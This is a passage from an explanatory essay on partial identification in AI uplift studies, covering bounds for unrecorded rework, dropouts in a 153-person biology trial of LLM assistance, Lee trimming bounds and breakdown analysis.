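# Bounds on AI uplift when key quantities are unobserved

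## What can an uplift study leave undetermined?

An uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers usually run one as a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the AI and compare the two groups on speed, quality or success. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour. They note that policymakers and AI developers increasingly rely on the results to decide how to deploy and govern new models.

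How much AI helps often depends on something nobody recorded. A team may time how long programmers take to finish a piece of code but never learn how much of it someone had to rewrite a month later. The data then fit a range of possible uplifts, and recruiting more programmers does not narrow that range. Econometricians have studied such problems systematically since the late 1980s. They call the subject partial identification, a name that became common in the early 2000s, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI unchanged.

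### What "uplift" means, and to whom

In these trials, uplift is the change that access to AI makes in a person's performance, compared with what the same person would do without it. Organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) frames uplift studies around how malicious users might use AI to cause real-world harm. Anthropic also focuses on malicious use, specifically involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gives no method for measuring uplift. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another, without comparing human performance. In machine learning, "uplift modelling" instead means a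 technique for predicting which individuals will respond most to a treatment.

Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses "researcher uplift" for the factor by which a researcher's total effective output rises. A researcher uplift of 2 does not imply that the time ratio (time with AI divided by time without it) is 0.5 on any particular task, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and people may spend the hours they save on different work.

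The word "uplift" also implies that AI helps, though it sometimes makes people slower. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift" a misnomer for that reason, and the *Principles and Guidelines* prefer the neutral "treatment effect". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and calls the notion "not well defined". It recommends several separate measurements of success along a laboratory protocol instead of a single yes-or-no test. The term is still usable if uplift can be negative and researchers spell out what "without AI" would have looked like.

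### Two results, one of them unseen

Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. For a programmer fixing a bug, T(1) is the number of minutes they would need with AI and T(0) is the number they would need without it, so the time saved is T(0) − T(1). Both numbers describe the same person fixing the same bug on the same afternoon, but only one can be observed. If the programmer uses AI, we observe T(1) and can never observe T(0), because a second attempt would benefit from the first. The missing number is the counterfactual performance. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, follows the statistician Paul Holland in treating its absence as the fundamental problem of causal inference.

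Randomisation solves the problem for averages. If a coin flip decides which bugs the programmers fix with AI, the bugs fixed manually are a fair sample of all of them, so their average time can be used to estimate how long the other bugs would have taken on average without AI. If everyone follows the assignment and nobody leaves, unlimited data would leave only one possible value for the average saving, which statisticians then call point-identified. The econometrician Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, thinks such an ideal experiment may be the only setting where scientists agree that missing results resemble the observed ones. Even there, the saving on any single bug stays unknown, and so, without further assumptions, does the share of bugs on which AI helped.

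An uplift estimate also depends on how the results are averaged, and one correct average can show a slowdown while another shows a saving. The exact quantity a study is designed to estimate is its estimand, and a full statement of it names the people, the tasks, the kind of AI access, the alternative to it, the outcome and the way of averaging. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 60. The mean of the two time ratios is 1.05, a 5% slowdown, but total time falls from 110 minutes to 75, a 32% saving.

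Real data show smaller versions of the same gap. METR's trial of early-2025 tools, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 coding tasks, is known for finding a 19% slowdown. Lijo reanalysed the public data and got 19% for the geometric mean of the time ratio, which counts proportional changes equally on short and long tasks, but 24% for total hours. The choice of outcome measure can matter more than the choice of average. In a survey by METR (2026), participants put the change in their speed at 3x (the median answer) but the change in the value of their work at only 1.4x to 2x.

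Studies also need to specify carefully what the control group uses instead of AI. Paskov and colleagues found that some trials give the control group only web search while others offer human experts, and one of their interviewees pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot. Studies must also specify when timing ends. Lijo argues that time saved should compare two whole workflows, each followed until someone uses the output. A trial that stops timing when the worker hands in the file measures something narrower.

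### An hour's task, with rework

An invented example shows how much the stopping point can matter. A task takes 60 minutes without AI. With AI, workers finish it in 30. Some share r of the AI-assisted results later proves unusable, and someone has to redo each of those by hand, at 60 minutes apiece. Such repair after the work first seemed finished is called rework. The average time with AI is 30 + 60r minutes, so the average saving is

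60 − (30 + 60r) = 30 − 60r.

The researchers timed only the first pass and know nothing about r. It is a sensitivity parameter, a number that stands for an unobserved quantity and that the analyst varies over a range.

If r could be anything from 0 to 1, the saving could be anything from 30 minutes to −30. These are worst-case bounds, which come from giving every missing outcome its lowest and then its highest possible value. Here they include both savings and losses, so we can't tell whether AI helps. If the managers, going by earlier projects, are confident that between 10% and 40% of the work comes back, the saving lies between 6 and 24 minutes, and the time ratio between 0.6 and 0.9. The interval from 6 to 24 minutes is called the identified set because it contains exactly the values that fit the data and the managers' assumption. The saving is only partially identified, because this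 set would contain more than one value even with infinitely many workers.

The limits of 6 and 24 minutes are also sharp, meaning they are the narrowest that the data and the assumption justify. Limits of 0 and 30 minutes would be valid but would discard information. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, uses the term "outer bound" for limits that are valid but not sharp.

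The calculation can also be run in reverse, starting from the conclusion that AI saves time and finding the amount of rework at which it fails. The saving, 30 − 60r minutes, reaches zero at r = 0.5, so the breakdown point is 50%. In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Masten and Poirier (2019) describe this approach as fixing a conclusion and then finding the weakest assumptions that support it, and they trace it to a 1995 paper by Joel Horowitz and Manski. Stronger conclusions fail at lower levels of rework, so, for example, "AI saves at least 10 minutes" fails once more than a third of the work needs redoing. Someone who knows only that rework is below 60% cannot conclude that AI saves time or that it doesn't, because the saving could be anywhere between −6 and 30 minutes.

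The formula favors unaided work by assuming it never needs repair. If a share s of the unaided results also needs repair, and each repair takes the same time, the saving becomes 30 − 60(r − s), so only the AI's excess rework reduces it. With s at 10%, the range of 6 to 24 minutes moves up to 12 to 30. The repair time is also a guess. If redoing the task takes 90 minutes instead of 60, the breakdown point falls from 50% to a third. When the share needing repair and the repair time both vary, the breakdown point becomes a curve, called the breakdown frontier.

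### Why a larger sample does not narrow the range

Most published studies report a margin of error that covers only sampling error, the chance that these particular workers and tasks were unusual. Suppose task times in the invented study have a standard deviation of 20 minutes in each group. The table shows what happens as the study grows, using 95% margins.

| Tasks in each group | First-pass saving (minutes) | Saving with 10% to 40% rework (minutes) | The same range with the sampling margin added at each end |
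|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 ± 11 | 6 to 24 | −5 to 35 |
| 2,500 | 30 ± 1.1 | 6 to 24 | 4.9 to 25.1 |
| 250,000 | 30 ± 0.1 | 6 to 24 | 5.9 to 24.1 |

Sampling error and uncertainty about rework both matter with 25 tasks in each group, but with 2,500, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about rework. A team that then publishes "30 minutes, give or take one" has precisely estimated the wrong quantity, because its figure leaves out rework.

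In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans formally distinguished sampling error from the limits that remain without it. Koopmans proposed imagining that researchers already knew the full distribution their observations come from, and then asking what they still could not determine. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a review of the field, opens with the same question. Manski (2026), in *Acceptance speech*, given for a BBVA Foundation prize, complains that researchers measure statistical imprecision, which disappears in large samples, and assume that the quality of their data is high.

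The team in the example could narrow its answer by following some tasks into use. If it picked 100 AI-assisted tasks at random and found that 25 came back, it could estimate r at 25%, give or take about 8 points, and the saving at 15 minutes, give or take about 5. Those 100 follow-ups would narrow the answer more than another quarter of a million first-pass timings would.

### What goes unrecorded

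In real studies r has plenty of company. The quantities most often missing are these:

- Rework. Anthropic's estimates of time saved in conversations with its model Claude leave out whatever time people spend on the task outside the conversation.
- Time without AI. When everybody used AI, someone has to guess it: METR (2026) had a language model do so for 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff.
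- Dropouts' results. In METR's late-2025 developer trial, METR (2026) reports, one participant completed none of the tasks that chance had assigned to the no-AI condition.
- Withheld tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of that trial because they did not want to do them without AI.
- Changed task mix. People with AI choose different work, and METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows that uplift on the old tasks, uplift on the new tasks and uplift in value are then separate quantities.
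- Users' skill at drawing out the model's ability. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in a complete novice, and possible success on the same question after six months of learning the tools.

These gaps can bias an estimate in either direction. METR thinks its late-2025 estimate was probably too low because some tasks and AI enthusiasts were missing from the data. Epoch AI, a research group that also relied on language models' guesses of unaided time, describes its figures as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. Unrecorded rework also usually makes AI seem more helpful than it is. These errors may not cancel, so a study with several of them needs a sensitivity parameter for each.

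### Manski's programme

Researchers used bounds before the term "partial identification" existed. The economist Ragnar Frisch derived some in 1934 for regressions with badly measured data. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested treating surveys cautiously, by assuming nothing about the people who did not answer. Cochran later played the idea down because he thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

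Manski studied missing outcomes in 1989 and treatment effects in 1990. Suppose 80% of a sample answers a yes-or-no question and 70% of those say yes, so 56% of the whole sample has said yes. The other 20% could all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share lies between 56% and 76%. The width of this range equals the share of missing answers, however large the survey is. Manski extended this approach to treatment effects by counting the results people would have had under the other treatment as missing answers.

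An analyst can then add assumptions one at a time to narrow the range. But the more the analyst assumes, the less reason others have to believe the result, which Manski named the law of decreasing credibility. For the 60-minute task, making no assumption about rework gives a range of −30 to 30 minutes, and few people could object to it. Assuming rework of 10% to 40% narrows the range to 6 to 24 minutes, but the reader has to trust the managers. Assuming zero rework gives exactly 30 minutes, but hardly anyone with office experience would believe it.

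Manski calls exact answers that rest on assumptions of that last kind "incredible certitude". The main example in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) is the US Congressional Budget Office's March 2010 prediction that health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office's 25-page letter expressed no uncertainty about that figure but gave only a "broad range" for the following decade. Manski saw no good reason to express uncertainty about the second decade and not the first. He also describes "dueling certitudes", where analysts reach contradictory predictions from different assumptions. Two companies could do this with the invented study if one assumed 10% rework and announced 24 minutes while the other assumed 40% and announced 6. They would seem to disagree about AI, although their only disagreement would be over how much rework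 to assume.

A less noticeable way to get a single number is to change the estimand. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) accuses fellow economists of doing this when they see that they cannot pin down the effect that matters for policy. They instead estimate an effect in some narrower group because they can pin that down. Economists who favour such designs, among them Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, speak of a "credibility revolution", and a trustworthy answer to a narrow question can be useful. First-pass time, for example, is worth knowing, but it is misleading to present it in a headline as time saved.

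Practitioners have resisted ranges since Manski first presented bounds in public, at a conference in 1988, where the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski answers that most people make sensible judgements about probabilities when asked, and that policymakers are unlikely to be worse at it than everyone else.

Cochran's complaint is harder to dismiss, because a range from −30 to 30 minutes does little to help anyone choose software. Narrowing the range requires an assumption, and Manski concedes that credibility is subjective and that the law gives no rule for judging it. The managers' 10% to 40% could be wrong, which would make the range of 6 to 24 minutes wrong too.

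## What can a trial conclude when participants drop out?

Randomisation makes the two arms of a trial comparable at the start. Some participants then fall ill, find a job or give up, and because access to AI may affect who leaves, those who remain in each arm may no longer be comparable. Researchers can miss rework altogether, but they know how many results are missing because of dropouts. If each result is either a success or a failure, each missing one has only two possible values, so worst-case bounds are easy to calculate and sometimes narrow enough to be useful.

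### A trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind AI chatbots) help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of such work. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to attempt five tasks, for hourly pay and a bonus at the end.

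The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to an Internet arm, with ordinary online resources but no AI. The other 77, the LLM arm, had the same resources plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs before assignment, and nobody received training in the laboratory work. The staff who judged the results did not know which arm a sample came from. The team registered its main outcome before the work began and its analysis plan before learning who was in which arm.

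The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. In the LLM arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the Internet arm. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. The team had planned for rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without, and experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 27% and 12%. Because the actual rates were so much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

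Single tasks were easier, and cell culture gave a clearer result. In that task, 53 of 77 people succeeded with LLMs (68.8%) and 42 of 76 without (55.3%), a difference of 13.6 percentage points. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Differences on the other four tasks ranged from −2.8 to +6.3 points. The LLM arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

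Hong and colleagues combined this evidence by fitting a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has 95% probability under the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. LLM access most likely helps modestly. But the team chose the model after seeing the results, which gave them more freedom than if they had registered it beforehand, so I would give the 1.42 less weight than the main comparison.

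The participants themselves were less positive about LLMs. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs came to rate their help lower, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Participants who used LLMs more did no better in cell culture than those who used them less. The team suggests that beginners may not have used the models to their full potential, in which case more practised users would gain more.

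All these figures include people who left early. Thirteen people in the LLM arm and 12 in the Internet arm attended fewer than 35 sessions. The average attendance figures imply that these 25 people attended roughly 27 sessions on average, so most did not leave at the start. The main analysis treats whatever they had not finished as a failure, though nobody knows what they would have achieved in the remaining sessions.

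### The worst case in each direction

Suppose we want the effect of LLM access had everyone attended in full. Write s₁ for the share of the LLM arm known to succeed and m₁ for the share whose result under full attendance is unknown. As with Manski's unanswered survey questions, the arm's success rate lies between s₁ and s₁ + m₁, and the Internet arm's likewise between s₀ and s₀ + m₀. The effect is smallest when the LLM arm gets its lowest rate and the Internet arm its highest, and largest in the opposite case:

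s₁ − (s₀ + m₀) ≤ effect ≤ (s₁ + m₁) − s₀.

The width of this range is m₁ + m₀, the sum of the two missing shares. The bounds are sharp because every way of filling in the missing results is consistent with the data. Joel Horowitz and Manski developed a general framework for such bounds in trials with missing data.

The same reasoning applies to outcomes with more than two values if they have a minimum and a maximum. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive the bounds for ratings from 1 to M, where the width of the range for the average is M − 1 times the missing share. Task times have no natural maximum, so a single missing time leaves the average without an upper bound unless researchers impose a maximum. The method also covers only outcomes lost after randomization, so the missing share excludes tasks that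 people withhold beforehand, as METR's developers did.

For the core sequence, Hong and colleagues report a difference of −1.56 percentage points and a ratio of 0.80 among the 64 people in each arm who attended in full. Only 4 successes in the LLM arm and 5 in the Internet arm produce both figures. All nine successes therefore came from full attenders, leaving the outcomes of all 25 low attenders unknown. Depending on those outcomes, the LLM arm's success rate could be anything from 4/77 to 17/77 (5.2% to 22.1%), and the Internet arm's from 5/76 to 17/76 (6.6% to 22.4%). The effect lies between −17.2 and +15.5 percentage points.

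That range is too wide to be very useful, and its ends are hard to believe. The upper end requires all 13 low attenders in the LLM arm to complete a sequence that 60 of the 64 people who stayed did not complete. If we assume that low attenders would have done no better as a group than full attenders in the same arm, the range narrows to between −2.6 and −0.3 points. People who are struggling seem more likely to leave, which supports the assumption, but someone who leaves for a better job may be unusually able. Even if the assumption holds, the negative sign means little because the arms differ by only one success.

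In cell culture, 51 of 64 full attenders succeeded with LLMs and 40 of 64 without. The totals for the whole arms are 53 and 42, so two low attenders in each arm also succeeded. That leaves 11 people in the LLM arm and 10 in the Internet arm whose outcomes are unknown. If all the unknown cases in the Internet arm would have succeeded and none in the LLM arm, the effect is 53/77 − 52/76, or +0.4 percentage points. Under the opposite assumption, it is 64/77 − 42/76, or +27.9 points. On this calculation, LLM access helped the participants of this trial on average, whatever the missing people would have done.

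The margin is tiny, since one person accounts for 1.3 points. It also depends on the assumption that the four low attenders who succeeded would still have done so with full attendance. I find that hard to doubt, because extra time in the laboratory would not undo a success already on record. Without that assumption, the range becomes −2.2 to +30.5 points, so the effect could be negative.

### Counting dropouts as failures

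There is a good case for ignoring these bounds. Hong and colleagues set out to measure whether people complete the tasks within the study, and someone who left without finishing did not complete them, so no outcomes are missing for that estimand. The guidance for drug trials that the team followed calls this a "treatment policy" strategy, meaning that whatever people do after assignment, including leaving, is part of what the study measures. The estimates are then −1.4 points for the core sequence and +13.6 for cell culture, with ordinary confidence intervals instead of bounds.

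This estimand is also closer to what happens outside a laboratory, where people give up too. If AI keeps beginners at a task they would otherwise have abandoned, that persistence is part of the uplift. But students in a paid summer study leave for reasons such as a holiday or the start of term, which might not stop a determined person. To estimate what a determined person could do, perhaps for comparison with a risk threshold, we need the result the trial would have had if everyone had stayed, and the bounds apply to that result.

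A single paper can use both approaches. Hong and colleagues also report that people with LLMs succeeded in cell culture about six days earlier. For this analysis, they used what the drug guidance calls a hypothetical strategy, treating people who left as if only their later records were missing. The usual justification is that those people would have progressed much like the people still working at that point. The six-day figure therefore depends on an assumption about dropouts, unlike the 13.6-point figure.

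A comparison of full attenders alone is harder to interpret. It gives 79.7% with LLMs against 62.5% without, a difference of 17.2 points. This is statistically significant at the 5% level, while the difference between the whole arms narrowly misses that threshold. But the people who stayed in the LLM arm may differ from those who stayed in the other arm, and random assignment no longer protects against such differences once everyone else is dropped. Interpreting the 17.2 points as the uplift for any particular group therefore requires a further assumption.

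### Lee's trimming bounds

In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009), the economist David Lee faced this problem in a trial of the Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. He wanted to know whether the programme raised hourly wages, but only people with jobs have a wage to record. Four years after random assignment, about 61% of those offered a place were working, compared with 57% of the control group. Worst-case bounds, which required assuming a maximum wage, allowed anything from halving wages to doubling them.

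Lee obtained a much narrower range by bounding the effect for only some of the participants. In the laboratory trial, his method divides participants into four groups: those who would attend in full in either arm, those who would do so in neither, those who would do so only with LLMs, and those who would do so only without them. Nobody can tell from the records who belongs to which group, because each person was in only one arm.

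Lee's key assumption, monotonicity, is that being assigned LLMs may make some people stay or make some people drop out, but not both. The Internet arm kept 64 of 76 people (84.2%) and the LLM arm kept 64 of 77 (83.1%). Because the LLM arm kept a smaller share, the assumption here has to be that nobody stays only because they have LLMs.

1. The 64 full attenders in the LLM arm would all have attended in either arm. Of these, 51 succeeded, or 79.7%.
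2. The 64 full attenders in the Internet arm are mostly people of the same kind, plus a few who would have left if they had been given LLMs. Randomisation reveals how many. The excess is (84.2 − 83.1)/84.2, which comes to exactly 1/77 of the 64, or 0.83 of a person.
3. We don't know whether the excess people succeeded. Removing 0.83 of a failure raises the Internet arm's rate to 40/63.17, or 63.3%. Removing 0.83 of a success lowers it to 39.17/63.17, or 62.0%.
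4. Subtracting each figure from 79.7% gives an effect between +16.4 and +17.7 points.

With an outcome such as wages, the analyst trims the highest or lowest values in the same proportion. Lee proves that the bounds are sharp for the average effect among people whose results the study would record whichever group they were assigned to. The bounds don't cover anyone else, including people whom AI might have kept from giving up.

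In the Job Corps data, the method removes 6.8% of the recorded wages in the programme group. It puts the effect on wages between about −2% and +9%, a range one fourteenth as wide as the worst-case range. At week 90 the range is 4.2% to 4.3%, although about 54% of wages are missing. The width depends on the difference between the two arms' missing shares, so a trial that loses half the people in each arm can still give a very narrow range.

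All of this narrowing comes from assuming monotonicity. Lee describes a method by Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin that doesn't need this assumption, provided the shares retained in the two arms add up to more than 100%. In the laboratory trial they add up to 167%. Up to about 13 of the 64 full attenders in the Internet arm might then have left if they had been given LLMs, and up to about 12 of the 64 in the LLM arm might have left without them. Trimming both arms accordingly gives a range of −3.2 to +45.3 points. Without monotonicity, moving to a narrower population therefore widens the range.

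I doubt that monotonicity holds exactly. A chatbot could encourage one beginner who was close to quitting and exasperate another until they left, and attendance in the two arms would still be nearly equal. Lee offers a partial check for trials where the arms retain equal shares of participants. Under monotonicity, the people who stayed should have similar backgrounds in both arms, and here they do. Prior biology experience averaged 4.6 on a 30-point scale among full attenders with LLMs and 4.3 among those without, and none of the other background measures differed significantly. But with 64 people per arm, the check could easily miss a moderate difference, and it cannot detect a violation if the people the chatbot kept in the trial had similar backgrounds to those it drove away.

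One more dropout from the Internet arm would also have put its retention below the LLM arm's, and the analyst would then have trimmed the LLM arm instead. Lee warns that his confidence intervals may be inaccurate when retention is this close to equal, and recommends also reporting the untrimmed comparison, which here is a difference of 17.2 points among full attenders (95% interval 1.5 to 31.8).

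The table collects the answers for cell culture, before any allowance for sampling error.

| Whose success, and when | Assumption about dropouts | Effect of LLM access (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 153, within the study | None needed | +13.6 |
| All 153, had everyone attended | None | −2.2 to +30.5 |
| All 153, had everyone attended | Successes on record would stand | +0.4 to +27.9 |
| All 153, had everyone attended | The same, and low attenders would do no better than full attenders in their arm | +6.3 to +24.4 |
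| People who would attend in either arm | None | −3.2 to +45.3 |
| People who would attend in either arm | Nobody stays only because they have LLMs | +16.4 to +17.7 |

For the effect under full attendance, I would use the third row, because its assumption is close to certain and it covers everyone in the trial. The last row looks far more precise, but it assumes monotonicity, and a reader who rejects that assumption has to use the row above it.

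### Adding sampling error

Each end of a range is an estimate from 153 people. In the third row, the lower end of +0.4 points has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the upper end of +27.9 has a standard error of about 7.1. Extending each end outward by 1.96 standard errors, as for an ordinary 95% interval, gives −14 to +42. In repeated trials, an interval built this way would contain the whole identified set at least 95% of the time.

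Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that researchers may only need an interval that covers the true effect, a single number in the set, rather than the whole set. If the set is wide and the effect lies at its lower end, the interval misses the effect only when the lower limit is too high, and the same reasoning applies at the upper end. The analyst can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end instead of 2.5%, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645.

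This reasoning fails when the set is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends and an error at either one can miss it. With a set of zero width, a multiplier of 1.645 would give only 90% coverage. Imbens and Manski therefore modified their interval so that its coverage holds up at every width. In the form that Lee gives, the multiplier C solves

Φ(C + width / larger standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

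where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At zero width the solution is 1.96, and as the set widens it falls towards 1.645. The cell-culture range is 27.4 points wide, or 3.7 times the larger standard error, which is enough to bring C down to 1.645. The interval then runs from 0.4 − 1.645 × 7.5 to 27.9 + 1.645 × 7.1, or about −12 to +40 points.

So the estimated effect is positive even in the worst case for dropouts, but the trial can't rule out zero once sampling error is included. With the same success and dropout rates, a trial would need about 140,000 participants to bring the lower limit above zero, because the lower end of the range is so close to zero. Keeping more of the 153 people in the laboratory would raise that lower end directly, unless their results matched the worst case.

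For the core sequence, the same calculation gives an interval of about −26 to +25 points, though the normal approximation is rough with so few successes. This interval includes the 21.6-point gain the team designed the trial to detect, but the interval for completion within the study, −9.9 to +6.9 points, excludes it. A reader could therefore fairly conclude that mid-2025 models did not produce a gain of that size among these participants, dropouts included, but not that the models would have failed to do so with full attendance.

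Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the modified interval relies on a hidden assumption of superefficiency, which here means that the estimate of the set's width becomes unusually precise as the true width approaches zero. Stoye re-analysed the problem with and without this assumption. Worst-case bounds for dropouts satisfy it because their width is the missing share, and a share near zero has hardly any sampling error. Researchers who calculate the bounds in some other way need to check whether the assumption holds.

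### Using what dropouts left behind

The people who left the laboratory had already filled in surveys, kept notebooks and, in the LLM arm, typed thousands of questions into chatbots, and some of that information can narrow the bounds. Lee shows that an analyst can trim separately within groups defined by traits measured before random assignment, then average the results, and that this never widens the bounds. The method works best when the traits predict the outcome well. Of the traits that Hong and colleagues examined in the laboratory trial, only nonverbal reasoning clearly predicted success in cell culture. But they measured it at the end of the study, in the 127 people who took the test, so it cannot be used to define the groups. They could have given the test on the first day at no extra cost.

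Baseline traits do not narrow the worst-case bounds, because a missing result could still be a success or a failure whatever the person's background. Narrowing them requires an assumption that connects the records of people who left with their missing results. Chen and colleagues propose one for a "weak shadow variable", a measurement that is available for everybody and related to the outcome. They assume that among people with the same true outcome, the measurement does not depend on whether the outcome is missing. The measurement may be noisy or biased, as long as its errors follow the same pattern for everyone.

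An invented example shows how this helps. Suppose independent raters grade every participant's notebook from the first two weeks as promising or not. Among people who stayed, 80% of those who eventually succeeded had a promising notebook, and 30% of those who failed. Among people who left, 40% had one. If q is the share of leavers who would have succeeded, the assumption implies that

30% + 50% × q = 40%,

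so q is 20%. Here a single yes-or-no grade replaces the whole range from 0% to 100% with one number. When the outcome has more than two levels, such a grade usually leaves a range, but a narrower one.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on real customer-service conversations, where many customers never leave a rating. They had LLMs read each conversation and score how satisfied the customer seemed. Those scores made the ranges for average satisfaction about 89% narrower than the worst-case ranges. The midpoints were also about 41% closer to the truth than estimates from older missing-data methods.

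A laboratory trial would gain less. With 13 leavers in an arm, the 40% in the example has a standard error of about 14 points, which gives q a standard error of about 27 points. The assumption is also more doubtful in a laboratory trial, because somebody may leave after a bad first two weeks even though they would have recovered and succeeded. The leavers who would have succeeded then have worse notebooks than the stayers who did, so the calculation puts q too low. In the customer-service data, Chen and colleagues could check that the LLM's score added little or nothing to predicting who left a rating once they knew the customer's actual opinion. A trial team cannot run that check on its own dropouts, because the check requires the missing results.

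## How wrong can an assumption be before the conclusion changes?

The bounds for dropouts treat an assumption such as monotonicity as either true or false. But an assumption can be slightly wrong, and the conclusion may still hold if the error is small. Breakdown analysis finds how large the error must be before the conclusion no longer follows from the data. For the 60-minute task, that point was 50% rework.

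The analyst starts with a conclusion, such as "AI saves time on average", and a baseline assumption under which the data support it. A sensitivity parameter λ measures the departure from that assumption. At λ = 0 the assumption holds exactly, and larger values permit larger failures. For each λ the analyst works out the identified set, which runs from L(λ) to U(λ). The set never shrinks as λ grows, because everything possible at a small λ is still possible at a larger one. If the conclusion is that the effect is at least μ, the breakdown point is

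λ* = the largest λ for which L(λ) ≥ μ.

If the assumption is wrong by more than the breakdown point, λ*, the conclusion may still be true, but the data no longer establish it. The breakdown point is a single number even when the effect is known only to lie within a range, so its margin of error is easier to calculate. Masten and Poirier use a lower confidence limit for it, since the danger is overstating how wrong the assumption can be while the data still establish the conclusion.

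### From faulty records to hidden selection

The idea comes from work on bad data, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* by Manski and Horowitz (1995). The working-paper version, Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), assumes only that the analyst knows an upper limit λ on the share of records that are wrong. Suppose a company's records show that 60% of AI-assisted code changes pass review. If the errors can fall anywhere, which Horowitz and Manski call corrupted sampling, the true rate lies between 60% − λ and 60% + λ. If the errors strike records regardless of the true result, which they call contaminated sampling, the bounds are tighter:

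(0.6 − λ)/(1 − λ) ≤ true rate ≤ 0.6/(1 − λ).

If up to 10% of the records are wrong, the true pass rate could be from 50% to 70% under corruption and from 56% to 67% under contamination. The conclusion "at least half pass" has a breakdown point of 10% under corruption and 20% under contamination, so the tolerable error rate depends on the kind of error. Horowitz and Manski note that a breakdown point is of interest only to someone who knows whether the real error rate is above or below it.

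A second record can sometimes be used to estimate how many people were misclassified. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of developers at one company, identified AI users from the coding tools' usage logs. Of the 113 developers who never appeared in those logs, 36 had submitted at least one change that the company's system labelled as created by AI, so about a third of the comparison group may have been misclassified. Moving those 36 into the AI group and correcting the adoption dates of 87 others raised the estimated effect of adoption by about a sixth, from a coefficient of 0.354 to 0.410.

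Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, applied the approach to missing answers. About a quarter of weekly earnings were missing from the US census data they studied, and economists usually assume that people who don't report their earnings resemble those who do. In any demographic group and at any level of earnings, the share of reporters who earn less than that level may differ from the share of non-reporters who do. Kline and Santos's parameter is the largest such difference. At 0, reporters and non-reporters are alike, and at 1 the worst-case bounds apply. A value in between can be read as the share of non-reporters whom the observed data represent badly.

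On this scale, the finding that the payoff to schooling changed between 1980 and 1990 holds until the parameter reaches 0.175, but the finding that the pattern changed again by 2000 fails at 0.05. The same approach works for people who dropped out of the cell-culture task. If some share of them could have had any result and the rest would have done as well as the people who stayed in their arm, the estimated effect of AI access stays positive until that share reaches 89%.

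For studies without random assignment, Masten and Poirier measure how far the choice of treatment may depend on its results. Write X = 1 if a programmer uses AI on a task, Y₁ and Y₀ for the result with and without it, and W for the recorded features of the task. Their condition, called c-dependence, is

|P(X = 1 | Yₓ = y, W) − P(X = 1 | W)| ≤ c

for x = 0 and 1 and every possible result y. In words, someone who knew how the task would turn out could improve on the recorded features by at most c when predicting whether the programmer would use AI. At c = 0 assignment is as good as random among tasks with the same features.

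Even a small c can change the conclusion. Suppose programmers use AI on half of their tasks, and 70% of the tasks with AI and 60% of the others meet their deadline. The formulas for yes-or-no outcomes in Picchetti's *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025) imply that the conclusion that AI helps breaks down at c = 1/14, or about 7 percentage points. At that point, AI might have no effect. If 65% of tasks would meet their deadline with or without AI, and programmers used AI on only about 43% of the tasks that would miss theirs, the recorded rates would still be 70% and 60%.

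Picchetti extends the method to instrumental variables, which are nearly random factors that make people more likely to receive a treatment. An example is the order in which a company offers AI licences to its teams. The method is tested on a well-known study of how family size affects mothers' employment. That study used the sexes of a mother's first two children as the instrument, because they affect whether she has a third. The breakdown values were not statistically distinguishable from zero, so a very slight dependence between the children's sexes and the mothers' circumstances would be enough to overturn the study's conclusion.

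### When two assumptions fail together

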